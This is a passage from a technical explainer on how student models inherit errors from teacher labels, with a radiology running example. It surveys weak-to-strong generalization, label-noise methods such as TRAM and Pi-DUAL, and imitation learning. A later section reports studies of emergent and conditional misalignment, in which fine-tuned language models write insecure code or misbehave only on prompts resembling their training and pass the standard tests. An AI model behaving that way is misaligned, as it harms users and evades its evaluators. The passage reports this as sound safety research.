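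Early stopping and more data have different effects. More data reduces the noise but brings the student closer to the error it inherits from the teacher. Early stopping can limit both the noise and the inherited errors that are slow to fit, but it also limits how much the student learns of any parts of the truth that are equally slow to fit. It doesn't keep the student from learning a teacher's mistake that follows a simple, common pattern.

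### Finding out with correct labels

The teacher's labels alone cannot show whether any of these conditions holds, but Li and Cai show that the missing information can be small. For a student that is already trained, let s be its prediction and t the teacher's label. The gain is

E[t²] − E[s²] − 2E[y(t − s)]

Only the last of the three averages, a single number, requires correct labels. The hospital can estimate it from a random sample of patients whose true diagnoses it has established, by multiplying each true diagnosis by the difference between the radiologist's label and the student's prediction, then averaging the results.

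For the clear-looking films, about 50 verified cases would put the estimated gain of 0.107 two standard errors above zero. If the gain were half as large and the scatter the same, the hospital would need about 200 cases, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

A positive gain does not show that the hospital chose the best teacher. Suppose A is 1. One teacher has 1 unit of error that the student can represent and 2 that it cannot, so the gain is 1 and the student's error is 2. Another teacher has 2 units that the student can represent and 10 that it cannot, so the gain is 9 but the student's error is 3. Li and Cai warn against choosing teachers by gain, because it increases with mistakes that the student will discard. To compare m candidate teachers or mixtures of them, the hospital has to estimate at most m − 1 numbers that involve the truth.

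To correct the student, rather than just estimate its gain, the hospital needs to know b(x) for each kind of film. A random sample of verified cases is a poor way to learn this for rare kinds. If one patient in a thousand has an unusual implant that the radiologist always misreads, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including no such patient. The estimated gain could then look excellent even though the student repeats her mistake on every patient with the implant.

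## What do experiments show about which teacher mistakes students copy?

The hospital cannot tell from its labels which of the radiologist's mistakes the student has learned, but experimenters who plant the mistakes themselves can, because they know the true answers. Burns and colleagues ran the most direct tests of this kind in 2023 and reported them in an appendix to their paper on weak-to-strong generalization. They kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed only which labels were wrong.

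### Same accuracy, different mistakes

The simplest test used SciQ, a collection of science questions, to train classifiers to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. Burns and colleagues ran each question through a language model and used the model's internal numbers as features. Every teacher and student was a *linear probe*, a classifier that bases its answer on a weighted sum of its features. Each student had all the features but its teacher had only the first k, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly by giving the other features zero weight. The teachers trained on 10,000 questions with true answers and then labeled another 13,000 for the students.

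The students did little better than these teachers. They also agreed with their teachers considerably more often than the teachers were right, so they must have shared some of their mistakes. For example, if a teacher is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 90% of the time, both must be wrong on at least 20% of the questions, which is two-thirds of the teacher's mistakes.

The researchers then made labels with the same accuracy by flipping true answers at random. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels. Finally, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student trained on them was about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips, so it had averaged out the flips and kept the teacher's own mistakes.

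A radiologist's labels are most like the mixed ones, since some of her mistakes depend on the film and others don't. But the flips in this test were unrelated to the question, while her hidden evidence is usually somewhat related to the film.

### Planting mistakes in language-model training

Burns and colleagues also planted mistakes in the labels used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model on a particular task. For each dataset, they flipped as many of the true labels as a weak model would have got wrong. One version flipped the labels of random questions, and others flipped those of the longest or shortest questions. Two more versions flipped the labels of the questions on which the strong model, trained on true labels, was least confident, or of those it had answered correctly with the most confidence. The performance gap recovered varied widely, although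 every version had the same number of wrong labels.

Suppose 30% of the labels are flipped to the wrong answer. If the flips are random, similar questions have the right label 70% of the time, and a student that learns the majority answer can get them all right. If the flips fall on the longest 30% of the questions, every long question has the wrong label, and a student that learns this pattern scores 70%. To copy these mistakes, the student has to work out the right answer and then reverse it. So copying a mistake doesn't show that the student lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

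Students also began copying some kinds of mistakes sooner than others. With labels from an ordinary weak model, students often became more accurate at first and then began to copy the teacher's mistakes. When the labels on the longest questions were flipped, the copying began much sooner. When labels were flipped at random, students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping each run at its best true accuracy gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the teacher. The teacher's labels are a poor guide to when to stop, because a student that copies a mistake scores better on them. The 15 points measure how much PGR the student loses by copying the teacher's mistakes. A hospital could not count on gaining them,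 because stopping at the best true accuracy requires true labels.

### Putting the teacher's answer in the question

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's verdict to every question, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". This let the student predict every one of the teacher's mistakes from its own input. The students gained almost nothing over their teachers, with an average PGR of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

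The researchers repeated the test with a *confidence loss*, their most successful method for language tasks. It trains the student partly on its own answers:

training target = (1 − α) · teacher's label + α · student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

During the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. Training then pushes a confident student less strongly to change its answer when the label contradicts it. On the original tasks, this method achieved a PGR of about 0.8. When the question included the verdict, PGR fell to 0.046 ± 0.108, so the average gain was indistinguishable from zero, although several tasks improved.

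The method probably failed because it depends on the student's answers being independent of the teacher's. Once the student has learned to reproduce the teacher's verdict, training it on its own answers only reinforces the teacher's mistake.

### Why adding noise does not help

Burns and colleagues tried adding random flips to a weak teacher's labels to hide its systematic mistakes, since students can average out random flips. Students reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but they ended up no more accurate.

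Like the random flips discussed earlier, the added flips pull every average label toward one half but not past it. Suppose the teacher gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten on one kind of question and the right answer nine times out of ten on another. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces both majorities from 90% to 74%. The student still learns the wrong answer to the first kind of question, and it now needs more labels to learn either answer. The added flips in Blum and Mitchell's co-training scheme were instead meant to correct a teacher that missed positive examples equally often on every kind of page.

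Burns and colleagues tried other general remedies in the same experiments. Stronger regularization and a loss function designed for noisy labels gave no significant improvement. Training only on the weak teacher's most confident labels helped when the teacher's labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

### How much do students copy from real weak teachers?

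The planted mistakes show what can happen, but a real weak teacher makes many kinds of mistakes at once. Burns and colleagues found that when such a teacher was wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones did. The formulas in the previous section predict the opposite for students with unlimited data. According to them, a larger student should copy more of the teacher's mistakes because it can represent more of them.

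These findings are compatible, because the formulas describe the eventual result of training, while the experiments involved short fine-tuning of models that had already learned a great deal. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a mathematical model in which a student learns easy, task-specific features from its teacher and already has difficult features, which the teacher could not learn, from its broader earlier training. Such a student can rely on those features instead of copying the teacher's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues expect that superhuman models may be very good at imitating people, in which case the trend they saw would not protect those models from copying human mistakes.

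Disagreeing with the teacher is also not the same as being right. On chess puzzles, larger students agreed less with a given teacher but recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound that works in both directions:

|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C · √(disagreement between them)

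Here C is a constant, and the errors and the disagreement are Kullback–Leibler divergences. A student can be much better or much worse than its teacher only if it disagrees with the teacher a lot, and the bound doesn't determine whether those disagreements are corrections or new mistakes.

It would be more useful to know in advance which teachers a student can improve on. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar teacher and student were before the student's training. They used four teachers with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the tasks from Burns and colleagues. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated:

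similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure compares the models' probabilities as well as their final answers.

Students gained more when they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between teacher and student. After Goel and colleagues controlled for those differences, the correlation was −0.35, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. They caution that the correlation does not establish that lower similarity causes larger gains, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing what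 it can do.

These are the average accuracies over all 12 pairs and 15 tasks:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Same student model trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Either the teacher or the model trained on true labels is right | 89.2% |

On these averages, the teachers were wrong on 20.8% of the questions. On about half of those, the model trained on true labels was wrong too, so perfect labels would not have prevented the mistake. On the other half, where the model trained on true labels was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels avoided 71.9% of the teacher's mistakes and repeated the other 28.1%.

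Some of that 28% may not be copying. The questions have only two possible answers, so a student that makes its own mistake on a question the teacher got wrong gives the same answer as the teacher. Copying would be easier to detect on questions with many possible wrong answers, because two models rarely choose the same one by chance.

Students also learned some things from their teachers that models trained on true labels had not learned. On questions that the teacher got right and the model trained on true labels got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that only the teacher had. But these questions made up only about 3% of the total, and some may have been borderline ones that a second model trained on true labels would also have answered correctly.

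If a teacher and student share a mistake before training starts, the teacher's labels won't correct it. Shared mistakes may become more common as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

### A cue that misleads the teacher

The radiologist's mistakes come from relying on the patient's history, which is usually a good guide but sometimes misleads her. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a similar problem with image models. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. In 95% of the original training pictures, the background matches the bird, so a teacher trained on them learns to rely partly on the background.

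They used four such datasets and up to ten teacher–student pairs on each. Students of biased teachers did better on average than their teachers on all four datasets when mismatched pictures were as rare in the students' training data as in the teachers'. This gain shrank as the share of mismatched pictures in the students' data rose toward one half, although more of them might be expected to help by breaking the link between bird and background. More mismatched pictures helped only when the teacher had trained on balanced data.

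The likely reason is that a biased teacher mislabels mismatched pictures most often, so adding them to the student's training data adds mistakes. Liu and colleagues also derive this pattern for linear models. Let η_T be the share of mismatched pictures in the teacher's training data and η_S the share in the student's. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labels, the parts of their errors due to the background on a balanced test are proportional to

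- teacher: (½ − η_T)²
- student: (η_S − η_T)²

If 10% of the teacher's pictures were mismatched, the teacher's value is 0.16. The student's value is 0 when 10% of its own pictures are also mismatched, 0.04 at 30%, and 0.16 at 50%, where it has the same error from backgrounds as its teacher. In these models, the teacher's mistakes come from noise in its own training labels, and the background does not predict the true label, so the formula explains only part of what happens with real pictures.

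Liu and colleagues reduced the damage without knowing which pictures were mismatched. After the first round of training, they retrained the student on the pictures it was most confident about, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher was biased and the student's pictures were balanced, most of the benefit came from selecting the pictures. Skipping the selection lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group of Waterbirds pictures by 8.6 points, while replacing the special loss with an ordinary one lowered it by 2.4 points. The selection tended to remove mismatched pictures, which are the ones the teacher labels worst. That may be why the loss helped a little here, although Burns and colleagues found no benefit from using it alone.

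### The missing experiment

The students in all of these bird experiments could see the backgrounds, unlike the radiologist's student, who cannot see the patient's history. A brief search found no published experiment that gives a biased teacher a misleading cue and hides that cue from a strong student. The student cannot predict the random flips in Burns and colleagues' tests, but those flips do not come from a cue that is also informative.

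Waterbirds could provide such a test. A teacher that goes entirely by the background would label the whole pictures, and the student would train on the same pictures with the backgrounds blanked out. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures of each type of bird, then 95% of the waterbirds have the right label, and the student should learn to recognize waterbirds even though its teacher gets every mismatched picture wrong. If the background matches only half the time, waterbirds and landbirds get each label equally often, so the student can't learn to tell them apart from the labels.

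The theory therefore predicts that hiding the cue helps only if the cue is right often enough in the pictures the teacher labels. The comparison would need a second student that is trained on the same labels but sees the backgrounds. It would also need a check for traces of the background, such as light reflected on the bird, that a strong student might use to partly recover the cue.

### X-ray labels from written reports

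In some medical imaging datasets, the labels come from evidence that the student lacks, although experimenters did not plant the mistakes. *CheXpert* (2019) describes 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A computer program produced the training labels by searching each radiologist's written report for 14 findings, without using the film. The radiologist often had the patient's history as well as the film, while the student has only the film.

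Jain and colleagues also measured how well the film labels and the report labels agreed for their 500 studies from this collection, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged between 0.31 and 0.43 across eight findings, depending on how they counted reports that expressed uncertainty. It was highest, at 0.74, for devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and was at most 0.10 for a widened central part of the chest.

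Whether these mismatches would average out depends on their causes. In 65 studies, the report described fluid around the lungs but the film showed none. Jain and colleagues attribute this partly to earlier films, which led doctors to mention a "trace residual" they would not have seen on the new film alone. If nothing on the new film identifies such patients, a student can learn only how common these mismatches are.

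The student could learn other mismatches in full. In 100 studies, a general finding called lung opacity was positive on the film but negative in the report labels. Jain and colleagues suspect the cause was an instruction to mark only the most specific finding, so that a report of edema got no separate mark for opacity. Edema is visible on the film, so a student could learn to label films with edema as negative for opacity. The 101 enlarged hearts missing from the report labels may also follow a visible pattern, because many such omissions occur in intensive care, and a student may recognize intensive-care films from their tubes and wires.

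These are inferences from the causes of the mismatches. Comparing two sets of labels cannot show which mismatches a student has learned. Researchers would have to train a student on the report labels and check its mistakes separately for each cause to find out.

Jain and colleagues showed that the mismatches are far from random. They trained a language model to predict from a report what radiologists would mark on the film, using an image model's output as the training signal. They scored agreement with the film labels by F1, which combines the share of true findings that a method detects with the share of its detections that are correct. Their model scored 0.14 higher than the existing report-reading program and between 0.12 and 0.21 higher than a radiologist who had labeled the same reports.

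So the wording of a report helps predict where the report will differ from the film. A student that has only the film may be unable to predict these differences, because a word like "decreased" appears in the report and not in the image. Mismatches that follow a pattern in the report's wording can therefore be noise that the student cannot fit.

### Many cheap labels against a few careful ones

Labels from reports can still be worth using if there are enough of them. In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians to write simple rules for labeling reports, such as a search for a word beginning with "pneumo". Software then estimated each rule's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the rules, and combined their outputs into soft labels. The students learned from chest X-rays, knee X-rays, head CT scans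 or recordings of brain activity, and never received the reports.

For the head scans, one radiologist in training wrote seven rules, which were used to label 4,000 scans. The whole process took the clinicians less than eight hours. The researchers compared the student trained on these labels with one trained on 4,000 hand-labeled scans and another trained on 400, and made similar comparisons for the other tasks. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, scored out of 100.

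On average, students trained on rule labels came within 3.75 points of those trained on the full hand-labeled sets. They scored 8.5 points higher than those trained on a tenth as many hand labels, because the rules could label more cases, even though each label was less reliable.

Performance also kept improving as Dunnmon and colleagues added unlabeled cases. We would expect this if many of the rules' mistakes were noise, but it doesn't rule out inherited error. In the earlier pacemaker example, the student's total error also fell with every additional film, while the inherited part stayed at 0.25. The remaining 3.75 points could come from inherited mistakes or from noise that more cases would remove. Distinguishing them would require adding cases until performance stopped improving, or examining the student's mistakes on cases with verified answers.

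Combining several rules does not solve this problem, because rules that use the same report can all make the same mistake, just as doctors who have read the same history can.

Giving more weight to accurate rules can also be the wrong choice for the student, just as the more accurate radiologist in the pacemaker example was the worse teacher once there were enough films. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, the weights that minimize the teachers' combined error can be far from the best weights for the student.

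The choice of test labels also affects the results. If radiologists label the test films without the records, as they did for *CheXpert*, a student loses points for repeating a diagnosis that was correct but not visible on the film. If the test labels come from reports, a student can gain points for repeating the reports' mistakes. Measuring how often the student is right about the patient requires independent evidence, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

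### Radio signals labeled by a camera

Radiologists who write reports have seen the film, so they can misread it in ways that the student then learns. By contrast, the teacher and student had no input in common in RF-Pose, a system that Zhao and colleagues at MIT presented in 2018. The teacher, a vision model, located people's joints in video, and the student, a neural network, learned to predict those positions from radio signals recorded at the same time. Using only radio signals, the trained student was nearly as accurate as the teacher when people were in plain view. It could also locate people behind walls, although its training data included no such cases.

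Using separate sensors should turn some of the vision model's mistakes into noise. The model may miss an arm in poor light or mistake a poster for a person, and neither mistake depends on anything in the radio signal. But both sensors record posture, so if the vision model regularly misplaces the knees of people who are crouching, the radio network can learn to misplace them too. Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of mistake, but one could separate them by marking the joints by hand in frames where the vision model went wrong, then comparing the radio network's errors in badly lit frames with its errors in frames showing unusual postures.

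## Is it better to show the student the teacher's evidence during training?

In RF-Pose, the student's sensor cannot detect the evidence that misled its teacher. The opposite remedy is to record that evidence, supply it during training so that the bad labels can be attributed to it, and remove it at test time.

The radiologist labeled 37% of the clear-looking films "edema", although the true rate was 10%, because she carried old diagnoses forward. If the hospital had recorded which patients had edema on an earlier scan, a model could learn that she labeled 100% of those patients' films positive and 10% of everyone else's. The earlier scan isn't available at test time, so the model could either average over the two groups or use the rate for patients with no earlier edema. Averaging gives 37%, which a student would learn without the earlier scans anyway. Using the rate for patients with no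 earlier edema gives 10%, which is correct. The methods below differ in which of these two rates they use.

### How TRAM works

The method that Collier and colleagues built on their lazy-annotator example is called TRAM, for "transfer and marginalize", and it averages. Its network has three parts:

1. A shared part turns x into a set of features, φ(x).
2. A privileged head predicts the label t from φ(x) and z.
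3. An ordinary head predicts t from φ(x) alone.

Both heads train on the same labels, and each learns from its own errors. The shared part learns only from the privileged head's errors, because the procedure blocks the ordinary head's gradient (the signal used to adjust each weight) before it reaches the shared part. After training, the developers discard the privileged head.

With log loss, the gradient with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the label. Suppose an image has a wrong label, and the annotator's identity already leads the privileged head to give that label a probability of 0.95. The gradient's magnitude is then only 0.05, so the image hardly changes the shared features. A network that doesn't see the annotator's identity might give the wrong label a probability of 0.05. The magnitude is then 0.95, and the network may eventually memorize the image.

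The "marginalize" in the name refers to averaging over z:

p(t | x) = Σ p(t | x, z) · p(z | x), summed over the values of z

TRAM's ordinary head avoids computing this sum by learning the average label, E[t | x]. A student trained without z has the same target, so TRAM doesn't remove the inherited error, though it can help the student reach that target with fewer examples.

Collier and colleagues work out when z helps in a linear model, t = x · w + z · v + noise, where x has d features, the noise has variance σ² and z may depend on x. One regression uses x alone. The other estimates w and v together and replaces z at test time with its average for the given x, which the analysis assumes is known. If z adds the same variance s² to the labels at every x, the errors above the unavoidable minimum are:

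- x alone: u + d(σ² + s²)/n
- x and z: kσ²/n

Here k is close to d when z is unrelated to x. The term u is the part of z's average effect that no weighted sum of the features of x can reproduce. So z helps if it accounts for much of the variance in the labels, or if u is large. The advantage from a large u is less convincing, because the method is given the average of z for every x.

In the earlier severity example, d was 10, σ² was 1 and the radiologist's hidden evidence added a variance of 4. With 100 films, recording that evidence would reduce the error from 0.5 to about 0.1. With 10,000 films, recording it would hardly matter, because the error would only fall from 0.005 to 0.001.

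Collier and colleagues tested TRAM on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that people had relabeled. There z was the annotator's identity, reaction time and experience, and 79% of the labels were correct. They also had 16 existing models relabel ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and added a fake annotator that labeled at random. For ImageNet, z was which model gave the label and how probable that model considered it. These are the percentages of correct answers on test images:

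| Method | CIFAR-10H | Relabeled ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| TRAM | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| Distillation, teacher without z | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| Distillation, teacher with z | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| TRAM combined with distillation | 71.8 | 73.8 |

TRAM and distillation from a teacher that never had z each beat ordinary training by the same amount. Combining the two did best, so TRAM seems to add something that distillation does not. When Collier and colleagues removed the model's probability from z and left only the model's identity, TRAM's score on ImageNet fell from 72.5 to 72.0.

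### Which evidence helps

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) varied z while keeping the images and labels the same. They used CIFAR-10H, the similar sets CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, and ImageNet-PI, a noisier relabeling of ImageNet by models. For CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N, they chose a wrong label for each image whenever any annotator had given one.

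They compared the recorded z with three artificial ones. The first only flagged which labels were wrong. The second was the training label itself. The third flagged the wrong labels and also repeated them, but said nothing about the label when it was correct. These are the results for TRAM:

| Dataset | Correct labels | No z | Recorded z | Flag only | Label itself | Flag and wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
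| CIFAR-10H | 35.4% | 55.0 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10N | 59.8% | 80.6 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 48.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100N | 59.8% | 60.4 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 34.9 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-PI | 16.2% | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 41.0 | 56.5 |

Using the label as the privileged information z was much worse than using no z. The privileged head could then fit every training example from z, so the shared part of the network got almost no training signal and learned little about the images. With the best z, the privileged head memorized only the wrong labels from z, and the network still had to learn the correct ones from the images.

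The recorded z worked well on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-PI, where it described each label separately. On CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, it consisted of averages over batches of images, which are little help in judging whether a particular label is wrong, and TRAM gained nothing from it.

Nobody can use the artificial kinds of z in practice, because they require knowing which labels are wrong. But Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tried adding a different string of random numbers to each example's z, which raised TRAM's accuracy from 64.9% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N. The random numbers contain no information about the annotator, but they identify each example, so the privileged head can memorize an odd label without using the image.

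Enlarging the privileged head helped, because the head then did more of the memorizing. But making the shared part too large hurt, because the network began memorizing wrong labels from the images again.

### Separating the mistakes from the student

TRAM's ordinary head still has to fit every label, including the wrong ones. Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Pi-DUAL*, removed this requirement. During training, their network computes its scores for the classes as

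[1 − γ(z)] · f(x) + γ(z) · e(z)

where f is the student, e is a network that predicts wrong labels from z alone, and γ is a gate between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 1, e accounts for the label and f barely changes. At test time, only f remains.

For the clear-looking films, the gate would ideally open for patients with earlier edema and stay closed for the rest. The student would then learn a rate of 0.10, instead of the 0.37 it would learn with TRAM. This is the only method so far that could remove the error the student inherits from the radiologist.

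However, Pi-DUAL assumes that a label is a mistake if z explains it and x does not. If the patients with earlier edema all still had it, the labels would be the same and the correct rate would be 0.37, but Pi-DUAL would still learn 0.10. A recorded history shows why the radiologist wrote "edema", but not whether she was right. Pi-DUAL also assumes that the mistakes do not depend on x, so it does not correct for the radiologist's pacemaker habit.

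On ImageNet-PI, Wang and colleagues' method, Pi-DUAL, reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for the best earlier method that used z and 51.9% for the best one that did not. On CIFAR-10N, where the recorded z is poor, a method without z did slightly better than Pi-DUAL (86.6% against 84.9%).

Removing e from Pi-DUAL made no difference on ImageNet-PI, but removing the gate reduced accuracy to 47.8%, so the gain there came from giving less weight to suspect labels. Unlike SVM+, Pi-DUAL can put less weight on hard examples overall.

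### Does the content of z matter?

Provodin and colleagues argue that TRAM's gains come from the design of its network. They repeated the simulation in which Collier and colleagues made 30% of the labels on a sine curve random. The original networks had trained for 10 epochs. When trained for up to 200, a network without the privileged information z did as well as TRAM, and both converged to a flattened curve, E[t | x] = 0.7 sin(2πx), instead of the true one. Replacing z with zeros left TRAM's performance unchanged, so z contributed nothing in this simulation.

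TRAM also did not help on their four real datasets, and on the smoking and drinking data it was 2.5 points worse than ordinary training. But z in those datasets described customers, patients and asteroids, not how the labels were produced. These results show that TRAM is not a general way to benefit from extra evidence, but they provide little evidence about whether it can deal with wrong labels.

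Provodin and colleagues did not rerun ImageNet-PI, where the evidence is stronger. Wang and colleagues replaced the recorded z with random numbers in their own method, which tests the objection directly:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Pi-DUAL, random z | Pi-DUAL, recorded z |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 51.1 | 53.5 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6 | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
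| ImageNet-PI, less noise | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet-PI, more noise | 47.2 | 47.0 | 62.1 |

The random numbers account for about 70% of the gain on CIFAR-10N, so Provodin and colleagues' suspicion is largely right for that dataset. They account for about an eighth of the gain on CIFAR-10H and none of it on the noisier ImageNet-PI. Longer training is also no substitute when a network can memorize its labels. The ordinary network's test accuracy fell on CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-100N once it began to fit the incorrect labels.

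The two groups also disagree about why TRAM's advantage shrank from 0.8 points to 0.3 when Collier and colleagues cut their ImageNet network to a quarter of its size. Collier and colleagues conclude that TRAM helps networks large enough to memorize wrong labels. Provodin and colleagues suggest that the full-size network was underfitted (it had not yet learned all it could from the data) and that TRAM's design helped it catch up. But a smaller network should be more underfitted, so if they are right, TRAM's advantage should have grown.

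So the content of z can matter a lot, but these tests are favorable cases. In the noisier version of ImageNet-PI, 84% of the labels are wrong and z includes the labeler's confidence in each one, whereas few hospitals record how confident the radiologist was.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers training a language model can put the explanation for a bad label in the prompt. In *inoculation prompting*, they add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, train on the flawed responses, and leave the request out after training.

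In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned to do both. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

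They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated the wider misbehavior, though it still wrote insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed data in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. One of their tests resembles the problem of a misleading cue. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on data where every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score and all the others had low scores, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Instructing the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

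Both groups included a kind of control that TRAM's simulation lacked. Tan and colleagues tried a prompt that resembled a working one but did not mention the flaw in the code, and it did not prevent the misalignment. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, unrelated instructions also did much worse. The effect therefore depends on the content of the instruction, not just on changing the prompt.

Tan and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for TRAM's shortcut. If the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on that answer does little to change the model's general behavior. Wichers and colleagues found evidence that supports this. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training were also better at preventing it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, the model had not learned to follow instructions, so none of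 the prompts produced the behavior before training.

The method requires developers to know which behavior to name, and small changes in wording can change how well it works. To stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues told it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Inoculating against one behavior can also weaken another, as when the instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 use capitals less often.

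### Showing the evidence or withholding it

Withholding the teacher's evidence happens by default when no one records it. Showing it to the student requires a record for each label, and the batch averages in CIFAR-10N were too coarse for TRAM. Inoculation requires only a sentence, but someone has to know what to describe in it.

Withholding the evidence also fails if the student can infer the cue from its own input, as when Burns and colleagues put the teacher's verdict in the question. Showing the evidence can still work in that case, because the student can learn to use the explicit cue instead of its traces in the input. In the restaurant test, the instruction helped even though the student could see every mention of ambiance. TRAM gives weaker protection, because its ordinary head trains on all the labels and can use any traces of the cue that remain in the shared features.

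Neither showing the student the teacher's evidence nor withholding it reliably removes a constant bias. In the earlier example, the radiologist adds two points for a history of heart failure, which half of all patients have. If both points are a mistake, a student trained without the histories scores everyone one point too high, and so does one trained with TRAM. A model that learns the effect of history separately can remove this bias by predicting as if no patient had a history of heart failure. But if patients with that history really are one point sicker than their films suggest, only one of the two points is a mistake, and the right adjustment for a patient whose history is unknown is half a point. The student trained without the histories still adds a whole point and the other model adds nothing, so both are off by half a point.

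If the radiologist scores everyone one point too high, recording the patient's history does not help, because the error does not vary with it. Inoculation can deal with a habit that appears in every training example, but only because the model learned a different default in earlier training.

If the cue reappears after training, it can still affect a language model, because the model reads training instructions and later prompts through the same input and can keep the link between the cue and the behavior. A student that never had z has no input through which z could mislead it. The same is true of TRAM and Pi-DUAL once the parts that receive z are removed.

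Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could still bring out the wider misbehavior, although the training data showed the opposite. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern on three datasets. Inoculated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. Training on the model's own responses, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem without eliminating it. *Inoculation prompting* has the same weakness when a specially taught token replaces ordinary words. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every test prompt that resembled the training instructions increased misbehavior, although none contained the token.

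Such a link can form even if nobody adds an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Developers who rely on a cue's absence therefore need to test the model with prompts that resemble the training data, because the standard tests can miss the problem.

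## What changes when the teacher demonstrates actions instead of giving labels?

A driver who brakes or turns changes what there is to see a second later, whereas a radiologist's label for one film has no effect on which film comes next. In *imitation learning*, a student learns a task like driving by copying a teacher's actions. The student learns a *policy*, a rule that gives each action a probability based on what the student can see. The simplest method, *behavioral cloning*, treats recorded demonstrations as ordinary training data, with the student's view as x and the teacher's action as the label.

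A task is *partially observable* if x leaves out something that matters for choosing an action, such as a cyclist behind a parked truck. If the teacher can see the cyclist and the student can't, the cyclist is part of z.

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, gave the name *imitation gap* to the difference between a teacher's policy and the best copy a student can make without the teacher's evidence. They prove that a flexible enough student with unlimited demonstrations learns

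student's policy at x = E[ teacher's policy at (x, z) | x ]

With correct single labels, the same averaging over z gave the best possible prediction from x, but averaging correct actions can produce very bad behavior.

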